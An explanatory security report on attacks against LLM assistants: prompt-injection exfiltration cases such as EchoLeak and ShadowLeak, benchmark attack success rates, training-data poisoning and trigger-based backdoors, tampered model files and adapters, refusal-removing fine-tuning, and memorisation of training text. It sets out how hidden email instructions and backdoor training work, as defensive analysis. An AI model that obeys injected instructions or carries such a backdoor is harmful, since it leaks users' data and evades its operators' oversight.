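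EchoLeak's main advance on an earlier Copilot flaw was that the employee did not have to click on anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) recounts how, in February 2024, a researcher used a phishing email to make Copilot collect information from an inbox and put it in a link. The user still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production system. This seems too strong, since the earlier flaw already leaked data once the user clicked, and nobody is known to have stolen anything with EchoLeak outside the researchers' demonstration.

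Microsoft repaired its servers in May 2025 without customers having to do anything, and the researchers published their findings on June 11. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In both records, the attack requires neither an account nor any action by the user.

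Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw. A victim would have had trouble noticing one, because the email told Copilot not to mention the email, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft runs the service and could check its own records, so its statement is better evidence than a lack of customer reports would be, but it doesn't prove that there were no attacks.

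A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, was even harder for a victim to detect. It affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a demonstration in which a crafted email made the agent search for sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its own computers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. It also has no known victims.

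Copilot had more flaws of this kind after one attack chain was fixed. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists a flaw from March 2026 that let an outsider obtain information through "AI command injection", which is also Microsoft's term for EchoLeak. Exploiting the flaw required some action by the user, and Microsoft recorded no exploitation. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reports another command-injection flaw that June.

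### How often attacks succeed

An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In November 2025, a single strong attack got past Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 4.7%, that gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured figure for 100 is far lower, which suggests that attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed easily in others, so the insurer can't infer much about its own assistant from an average.

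Attack success rates on this kind of test have since fallen a lot. Gray Swan, the security company that ran that test, now has a benchmark built with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. The version in the Fable 5.1 system card contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked on many models. Fable 5.1 had no defences designed specifically for prompt injection, although other filters were on and sometimes passed requests to an older model. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

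These figures depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark contains. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts when it was released, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It scored 4.8% on the later version of the benchmark, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

A fixed set of attacks also doesn't change in response to a defence. For a harder test of coding assistants, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios using older Claude models, then ran it against newer ones in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports results with and without probes, detectors that check incoming content for injected instructions. All the models in the table reasoned in writing before acting.

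| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The probes make every model in the table harder to breach, but a patient attacker still succeeded against Fable 5.1 in almost half the scenarios. The test deliberately favours the attacker. Real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to break into, and the test's 200 attempts would give a company many chances to notice them.

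Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed benchmark and worse on this one, so a buyer can't rely on a single ranking. A developer's newest model isn't necessarily its safest either, since Sonnet 5 came before Fable 5.1 and resisted this attacker far better.

The success of an attack also depends on the kind of task. In February 2026, attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

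Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that when the models used a web browser without safeguards, attackers succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% of the time against Opus 5. With two layers of safeguards, one checking inputs and the other blocking dangerous actions, no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios.

The Decoder's headline suggested that this might have solved the problem for browsers, which goes further than the evidence. If each scenario were one independent trial, a system with a true failure rate of 2.3% would pass all 129 without a failure about one time in twenty. For the browser test in the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic generated the attacks by testing Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models. If it tested Opus 5 the same way, the zero comes from attacks designed for an older model, and an attacker working on Opus 5 itself might do better.

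### Designing for a model that will be fooled

Lower success rates are consistent with David C's claim that nobody can offer a guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, and OWASP's project leads, quoted by Help Net Security, tell developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who sent a different email to each of a thousand assistants could expect about one to work. Sending the same email to all of them would be more of a gamble, because they may all run the same model, in which case an email that works on one will probably work on many.

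Training and filters are still worth using. David C accepts that marking outside text as data makes injection harder, and the probes in Gray Swan's coding test cut successful attempts against Opus 5 by about 85%. But David C warns against any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely, and against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

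David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", an old term for a high-privilege program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". Its designers should therefore assume that an attacker may gain use of every tool it can call, and limit those tools accordingly. The limits should be in ordinary program code, which applies the same rule however persuasive the text in the context window is.

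A simple version of this idea came from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from a person or organisation, its privileges drop to what they are allowed to do. Suppose the insurer's assistant opens an invoice from a repair firm. While the invoice is in the context window, the assistant can do only what the repair firm could do, perhaps check the status of that one job. The model might still follow an instruction hidden in the invoice, but the software would reject a request for another customer's file.

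Applied to Copilot, the rule would have broken the EchoLeak chain at the fourth condition, because an outsider who sends an email has no right to read internal documents. It would also have made Copilot less useful. Employees want an assistant that can read a client's email and find the relevant contract, which requires outside text and private files in the same context window. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge this drawback when they recommend separating the two. A company could instead leave the files accessible and block the routes by which data can leave, for example by preventing the chat window from loading anything from outside. Copilot would remain more useful, but the company would have to find every route, and Microsoft missed one that ran through its own approved service.

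Safeguards that rely on another model's judgment can also fail. Willison (2026) discusses a demonstration from August 2026 in which a filter on Anthropic's coding assistant let a malicious program start. When the assistant noticed the program and tried to shut it down, the filter blocked the command. A reader pointed out that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, since the model had never followed instructions from the attacker's website. Willison recommends running unattended agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access, monitoring them, and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach. This advice applies to both kinds of attack.

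Monitoring can give a company some warning, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, and their failed attempts may show up as rejected tool calls. But some damage is too serious for a company to rely on monitoring alone. An insurer might accept that its assistant will occasionally misquote an excess, but not that it will send a claimant's medical records to a stranger. If the designers can't rule out such a leak with ordinary code, David C advises that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

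## Manipulation through training data and model files

An attacker can also tamper with the insurer's assistant before the insurer deploys it, by altering the text the model learns from or the file that contains the finished model. A change to the model's weights can affect every customer until someone retrains or replaces the model, and rewriting the system prompt may not undo it.

Data poisoning in the strict sense means tampering with training data, not a retrieval store, to change how the trained model behaves.

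### How poisoned data reaches a model

Pretraining is the stage of training that outsiders can most easily influence, because developers collect much of the text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a common collection of pretraining text. An attacker can also buy an expired web domain that a dataset still lists, so that anyone who later downloads the dataset receives the attacker's pages. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* cites 2023 research that found $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two large image datasets.

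Attackers can also plant text in website comment sections. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies text that strangers can post on other people's websites and presents a method for estimating how much of it gets through web crawling and the cleaning that developers do before training. Earlier experiments mostly ignored this cleaning, although it may remove much of what an attacker plants.

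Fine-tuning data is harder for a stranger to reach, since a company or its contractors often produce it. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, but researchers have studied this less. The attacker may not need many poisoned examples, since 100 were enough to give chosen words or phrases negative associations in a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues. A model poisoned this way might treat any message that mentions a certain repair firm as a complaint.

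Developers also train models on human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest rater could choose the harmful answer whenever a question contains a certain phrase, and so teach the language model to comply with harmful requests that contain it.

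Developers will probably notice an attack that only makes a model worse, because its scores on their ordinary tests will fall. A targeted falsehood is harder to detect. Vectra AI recounts a simulated attack, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, on a public collection of pretraining text called The Pile. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models with 1.3 billion weights produce 7.2% more harmful completions than clean models did. With 0.01%, the increase was 11.2%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

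Checking the models' answers against a structured database of medical knowledge caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This defence requires a reliable database of the relevant facts, which many subjects outside medicine lack.

### How a backdoor works

A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an unusual word in a customer's message. Makhlouf and colleagues planted a backdoor in each of four small, older models through fine-tuning. In 400 training examples, they paired a harmful instruction with a refusal. In another 400, they inserted a rare made-up word at a random position in the harmful instruction and paired the instruction with a harmful answer.

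Fine-tuning then minimised the sum

Σ ℓ(*x*, *y*) + Σ ℓ(*x* ⊕ *t*, *y*\*)

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss over a whole answer, *x* is an instruction, *y* is the refusal, *x* ⊕ *t* is the instruction with the trigger inserted, and *y*\* is the harmful answer. The two instructions differ only in the trigger, so the model must use it to choose an answer in order to lower both terms of the sum. The trigger is a made-up word that almost never occurs in normal text, so learning to respond to it barely affects the model's other behavior. The clean examples also train the model to keep refusing when the trigger is absent.

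| Model | Harmful answers when the trigger was present | Correct refusals when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95.2% | 78.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 89.5% | 84.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.1% | 78.9% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 85.7% | 98.7% |

The backdoor worked in all four models but was better hidden in some than in others. GPT-2 and Mistral failed to refuse about a fifth of the harmful requests that had no trigger, which a routine safety test might detect. Makhlouf and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn backdoors more thoroughly and that these backdoors may be less well hidden, but they base this on a comparison of TinyLlama with Llama 2 and say it needs more testing.

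TinyLlama's backdoor would be much harder to find. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess it, and there are about 140 trillion possible strings of ten lower-case letters. Guessing a similar string usually doesn't activate the backdoor either. When Souly and colleagues tried similar-looking triggers on their own backdoored models, the models mostly behaved normally.

Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Vectra AI cites experiments from 2024 in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. One kind trains a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. In the experiments, it taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoors harder to discover.

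### The 250-document study

Until recently, researchers usually described the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. This made large models seem safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. Souly and colleagues tested that assumption in October 2025, in a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

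The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They usually used about 20 tokens of text per weight, following a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

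Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it directly after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

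The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as unpredictable as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

With 100 documents, the attack did not reliably succeed at any model size. With 250 documents, it succeeded at every size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The smallest model learned the backdoor later than the others and ended with a smaller increase, about 240 compared with roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the results were almost the same at every size.

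The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training text that is, and how many documents an attacker would need in order to control 0.1% of the text, the share used in an earlier experiment.

| | 600 million weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Poison in 250 documents | 420,000 tokens | 420,000 tokens |
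| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

The poisoned share fell to less than a twentieth, but the attack still worked. If attackers need a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage, a bigger training collection gives no extra protection. It may even help them, because developers gather text from more places where somebody could plant it. One person could also write 250 web pages, while writing 155,000 would be a large project.

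Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the extra clean text. The trigger's rarity probably matters too. Ordinary documents almost never contain it, so they give the model few examples of other text following it.

The team also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

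They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, gave the same result. The finding therefore covers harmful behaviour in fine-tuning, but for pretraining the team tested only whether poisoning could make a model produce gibberish or switch languages.

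*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the study does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex behaviour such as stealing data. Anthropic similarly notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors in code or to get around safety training. The study's models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and it did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a gibberish backdoor did survive such training in models of up to 7 billion weights.

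Another limit is the ratio of text to weights, which Souly and colleagues tested only between about 10 and 40 tokens per weight in pretraining. Makhlouf and colleagues list 36 trillion training tokens for the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3, which is about 4,500 tokens per weight. With that much clean text, a backdoor might fade before training ended, or poisoned documents seen later in training might keep renewing it.

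A real attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data, which the researchers did themselves. Filters for low-quality text would probably remove many pages of gibberish. Anthropic argues that getting documents into the data, rather than the number of documents, was already the main obstacle for attackers, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer.

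### Follow-up work in 2026

Vectra AI had found no replication of the study by late August 2026, but several papers have extended the research. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) re-examined gibberish and language switching, comparing poisoned models with clean ones of the same design and training schedule. Its subtitle, "Regime-Dependent Scaling Exponents", suggests that the relation between poison and scale changes with training conditions, so 250 should not be treated as universal.

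*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) investigates whether poisoned web pages can make an assistant that has gone through all the later stages of training take an attacker's chosen action, rather than just produce text. For the insurer, a trigger that made the assistant send a file would be far more serious than one that made it talk nonsense. The paper also cites work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which the trigger need not appear explicitly in the training text, so a developer who searched that text for it might find nothing.

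### Tampered model files

Poisoning can succeed even if the developer builds every file itself and scans each one for malicious software. A malicious model file can steal an employee's passwords without changing the model's output. OWASP puts tampered files from outside the company under supply chain, which Invicti says includes "artifact-trust failure", meaning misplaced trust in a downloaded file. But OWASP's 2026 definition of poisoning, quoted by Vectra AI, also mentions manipulation of "model artifacts", so a downloaded model with a backdoor could fall under either entry.

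The most direct danger comes from file formats that can run code when loaded. Python programmers often save models in a format called pickle, which stores a series of steps for rebuilding an object in memory. An attacker can add a step that calls a function to run commands on the computer as soon as somebody loads the file, before the model has produced any output.

Formats that store only numbers prevent this, but they don't prevent tampering with the model's weights. Someone can fine-tune a backdoor into a model or edit its weights directly, then publish the result in one of these formats. Malware scanners look for harmful code, which the altered weights don't contain. Some other formats also store the model's sequence of calculations, and OWASP warns that a backdoor can be hidden there too, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that teaches security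 testing.

Adapters, which are smaller files that modify an existing model, carry the same risk. In the most common kind, called LoRA, the software adds the product of two small matrices to a large matrix of existing weights, so that *W* becomes *W* + *BA*. Suppose the insurer downloads a trustworthy model and then an adapter that improves its handling of legal language. The added term *BA* can also contain a backdoor, and checking the original model would not reveal it.

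The insurer can verify that a file came from the expected publisher and has not changed since, though this check does not help if the publisher's own model was poisoned. It can load unfamiliar files in an isolated environment. The limits on tools described in the previous section also help against a backdoored assistant.

### Fine-tuning subversion

Invicti reports that the 2026 poisoning entry "absorbs fine-tuning subversion". The phrase most naturally means using further training to undo or redirect what a model has already learned, especially its refusals. An attacker can download a model with public weights, or use a company's fine-tuning service, and supply the harmful examples themselves, without having to slip them into somebody else's dataset.

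*One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmful data can often remove a model's safeguards. Researchers have designed defences that make models resist such training, but the paper argues that these defences fail when an attacker adapts to them.

The damage can also be accidental. Qi and colleagues warn in the title of a 2023 paper, cited by Souly and colleagues, that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". An insurer that trains its assistant on old customer emails should repeat its safety tests afterwards, even if every email is harmless. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes reusable components among the entry points for attackers, so a company that fine-tunes on clean data can still inherit a problem from an adapter.

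### Attacks outside the laboratory

Malicious software in model packages is a well-documented problem. The best example comes from Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. The security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model there on May 7, 2026, and describes it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). The copy's description was almost identical to OpenAI's, except that it told users to run a loading script.

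The script first displayed fake training output. It then fetched a command from a public website and, on Windows computers, installed a program that collected browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. Because the command was on another website, the attacker could change the malicious program without editing the model's page. The attack did not require altered weights, and a safe format for the weights would not have protected anyone who ran the script.

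The page reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the accounts that liked the page had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The download count therefore doesn't show how many victims there were. HiddenLayer also found six other model pages with nearly the same script, all uploaded by one account in April.

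Other reports describe similar cases. Vectra AI cites a report covering 2025 in which the software company JFrog counted 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that a malicious dataset had run code on one of its processing machines, and it closed the two routes the attacker had used. The attack worked without anyone training a model, so it was not data poisoning.

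Attackers have poisoned training data outside the laboratory too, but the clearest cases involve older systems. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat abuse. Vectra AI also cites at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late 2017 and early 2018. MITRE ATLAS labels training data poisoning "realized", its highest level of maturity. But ATLAS covers AI systems of every kind, so the label does not show that anyone has poisoned a large language model's pretraining.

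The 250-document attack and Makhlouf and colleagues' backdoor were both experimental. The security company Mithril put a model with altered weights on Hugging Face, a public website, to demonstrate how somebody could spread false news. OWASP lists this case among its 2025 references on poisoning. None of the criminal cases described here involved a backdoored adapter.

People can fine-tune a model to remove its refusals without breaking into any system, so there may be no incident to record. One of the six malicious pages that HiddenLayer found had "uncensored" in its name, presumably because people look for models without refusals.

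Vectra AI searched several large industry reports, including Stanford's 2026 AI Index and a survey by the security training organisation SANS, and found no figure for how often data poisoning happens. A well-made backdoor gives no sign until somebody uses its trigger, so the lack of a confirmed case in a commercial language model is only weak evidence that these models have no backdoors.

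## Why models memorise training text, and what reduces it

A model can learn a stranger's phone number in much the same way as it learns an attacker's backdoor, but without anyone intending it. A model has memorised a passage when training has encoded that specific passage in its weights, and the sign of this is that the model assigns the passage an unusually high probability. The right prompt can sometimes extract a memorised passage word for word, but for some passages no known prompt does so reliably.

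### How a passage stays in the weights

After training has made a passage more probable, millions of later adjustments, made for other texts, may strengthen the effect, erase it or leave it alone. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured this in Pythia, a family of open models with published training data. They split the change in a passage's loss into contributions from each training text. The contribution of text *z* to the loss on passage *x* is

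−‖Φ(*x*)‖ · ‖*u*(*z*)‖ · cos(Φ(*x*), *u*(*z*))

Here ‖Φ(*x*)‖ is how sensitive the passage's loss is to changes in the weights, and ‖*u*(*z*)‖ is the size of the adjustment that *z* causes. The cosine measures how closely the adjustment's direction matches the direction that reduces the loss on *x* fastest. The adjustment lowers that loss if the cosine is positive, raises it if the cosine is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the cosine is zero.

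The cosine between a passage and its own adjustment was higher for passages that the model with a billion weights ended up memorising. It was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages that appeared more than five times in training, about 0.25 for memorised passages that appeared up to five times, and about 0.18 for passages the model did not memorise. Training on other text repeatedly counteracted the memorising of the often-repeated passages, so they needed more copies to stay memorised. It had almost no effect on the rare ones, which may be why a few copies were enough. The study used only 32 passages of each kind and simulated the adjustments from saved versions of the models, so the exact values matter less than the pattern.

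### Why a good model still memorises

One might expect a model that has learned general patterns to have no need of particular examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that it does need some of them. His argument concerns classifiers, which assign labels, and defines memorisation by comparing two training runs. For example *i*, with input *xᵢ* and label *yᵢ*, it is

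Pr[model trained on all the data gives *yᵢ* for *xᵢ*] − Pr[model trained without example *i* gives *yᵢ* for *xᵢ*]

A large difference means that the model gets the label right only because it saw that example.

Suppose the insurer trains a classifier on 50,000 old claims, and only one is for a beehive damaged by hail. If beehive claims turn up about once in 50,000, another will probably come along and remembering the label will help, but if this was a freak event, remembering it is useless. The training program can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so a classifier that ignores every one-off will also ignore the useful ones. When many categories are rare, these missed cases add up to a larger error rate. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 kinds of example, in which the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the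 examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a classifier that fails to fit the one-offs does about 7 percentage points worse.

This is a good argument for learning facts about rare things, but a weaker one for storing text word for word. A claimant's phone number helps to predict almost nothing else, unlike the beehive label, which helps with the next beehive. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also warns that it is unclear how far such theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

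Some memorisation also appears to bring no benefit. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) varied the training loss to change how strongly it pushed models to memorise. Across six model designs, a stronger push raised accuracy on examples the models had seen but left accuracy on new ones about the same. This doesn't show that a developer could reduce memorisation below its usual level without making the model worse.

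### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it took 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits to write down. A trained model that gives a string probability *p* reduces that to −log₂ *p* bits, and the reduction is the amount memorised. As the researchers added strings to the training data, the total amount memorised rose, then levelled off at the model's capacity.

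The number of bits a model stores per weight depends on the kind of data. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per weight for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 for random labels.

If the estimate of 3.6 bits per weight holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights can memorise about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Models don't spread this capacity evenly over their training text. If they did, 15 trillion training tokens would get 0.002 bits each, far too little to reproduce anything. A random ten-digit phone number takes only 33 bits, so the same capacity could in principle hold more than 800 million of them. The estimate limits the total a model can memorise, but it can't be used to tell whether a particular customer's number is included.

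Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text after carefully removing duplicates. With enough text, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. This suggests that an average passage, seen once in a very large collection, is fairly safe from word-for-word copying. Unusual passages are at greater risk, especially those that appear many times.

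### What makes memorisation worse

Early evidence on repetition came from models that other people had already trained. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave GPT-Neo models the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages the models completed rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of times a passage appeared in the data. Such a study can't easily separate the effect of repetition from other causes, since people may copy a passage often because it is simple or famous.

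Later researchers chose how many times each passage appeared in the training data. For *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 83 billion tokens of web text and book passages, with 500 passages at each level of repetition. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage. The table shows the longest exact continuation and, in brackets, how many of the 500 passages reached that length.

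| Copies in training | 1 billion weights | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

No model reproduced 50 tokens of a passage with fewer than eight copies. Eight is not a safe limit, however, because the models could still reproduce 32 tokens of the rare passages that Eichin and colleagues studied, which had at most five copies. Text can also have a measurable effect on a model before the model can reproduce it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages into training data up to 256 times, choosing at random how many copies each passage got. Four copies of a Wikipedia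 passage measurably lowered the loss of a model with 8 billion weights, but exact copying became detectable only at 16 copies.

Wei and colleagues also found that models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the inserted text less than models of the same size trained on 100 billion, even with the same number of copies. This seems to conflict with the 250-document poisoning study, but that study mostly enlarged the models along with the data, so the larger models' faster learning may have hidden the effect of the extra data.

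Xu and colleagues' table lists the effect of model size as strong, and it is one of the most consistent findings. In the GPT-Neo experiment, which deliberately sampled many repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages completed by 19 percentage points. To check that larger models weren't just better guessers, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6%, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern for computer code in a newer model, OLMo 3. The version with 32 billion weights reproduced the logic of training code 20% to 70% more often than the version with 7 billion.

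Carlini and colleagues expected memorisation to increase as models grew, unless developers acted against it. Google's Gemma models suggest that developers can offset the effect of size. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), a Google technical report, successive generations memorised less because of changes in model design and training.

A longer prompt can draw out more of the text a model has already memorised. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of prompt and 65% when given 450. Xu and colleagues revised this result, finding that short prompts worked best when they came from the very start of a training sequence, particularly in the smaller models. Copying fell sharply when the prompt came from further into the sequence, and longer prompts only partly reversed the drop.

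In a working assistant, other text usually comes before the user's words. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) placed a related or an unrelated document in front of 50,000 training excerpts and measured the probability of the next 32 tokens in three open models. They counted the excerpts for which this probability was above about one in nine million. Adding a document usually lowered the count, but strongly memorised text stayed above the threshold, and a few excerpts passed it only when the document was there. Because the threshold was so low, many of the counted excerpts would almost never appear in an actual reply. The insurer still can't count on retrieved policies to keep memorised text out of its assistant's answers.

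Memorisation also depends on when in training the model sees the text. When Wei and colleagues inserted text only in the first quarter of training, their billion-weight model had forgotten it by the end. When they inserted it only in the last quarter, the model memorised more of it than when they spread the same text over the whole run. They recommend putting sensitive text early in training. Eichin and colleagues' results suggest that this advice has limits, since later training barely disturbed the rare passages that Pythia had memorised.

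Fine-tuning is the last stage of training and often goes over a small dataset several times, so the model sees this text both late and repeatedly, which makes memorisation more likely. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on 100 books containing made-up sequences of 100 tokens. They then tested whether the model's loss distinguished these sequences from similar ones it had never seen. Their score is the chance that the test ranks a sequence from training above an unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.59 for sequences that appeared once and 0.90 for those that appeared ten times. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on the same emails ten times may get a score closer to the second, although the result also depended heavily on how much the training program adjusted the model at each step.

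### Removing duplicates and personal data

Removing repeated text from training data reduces memorisation, as expected if repetition causes it. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) compared models with 1.5 billion weights and found that the one trained on deduplicated text produced about 20 times less training text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that deduplication does not harm a model's predictions and sometimes improves them. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) says deduplication is now standard practice. Yet OWASP's 2025 entry on sensitive information disclosure does not mention it. The entry recommends scrubbing sensitive content from training data and using differential privacy.

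Deduplication works less well on near-copies, because common tools delete only exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. When Shilov and colleagues replaced four tokens in each copy of their 100-token sequences, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. With 32 tokens replaced, it was still 0.68. In The Pile, almost 30% of the repeated sequences they examined had a near-copy that differed by four tokens or fewer. The insurer's emails probably contain many near-copies, because customers quote earlier messages and staff reuse templates with one name changed.

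Scrubbing removes sensitive text from the training data. A model can't memorise a claim number that isn't in its training data, so scrubbing works only as well as the software that finds the claim numbers. That software has to recognise every format and misspelling, and a large collection can contain a lot of sensitive text, such as the thousands of live passwords in Common Crawl.

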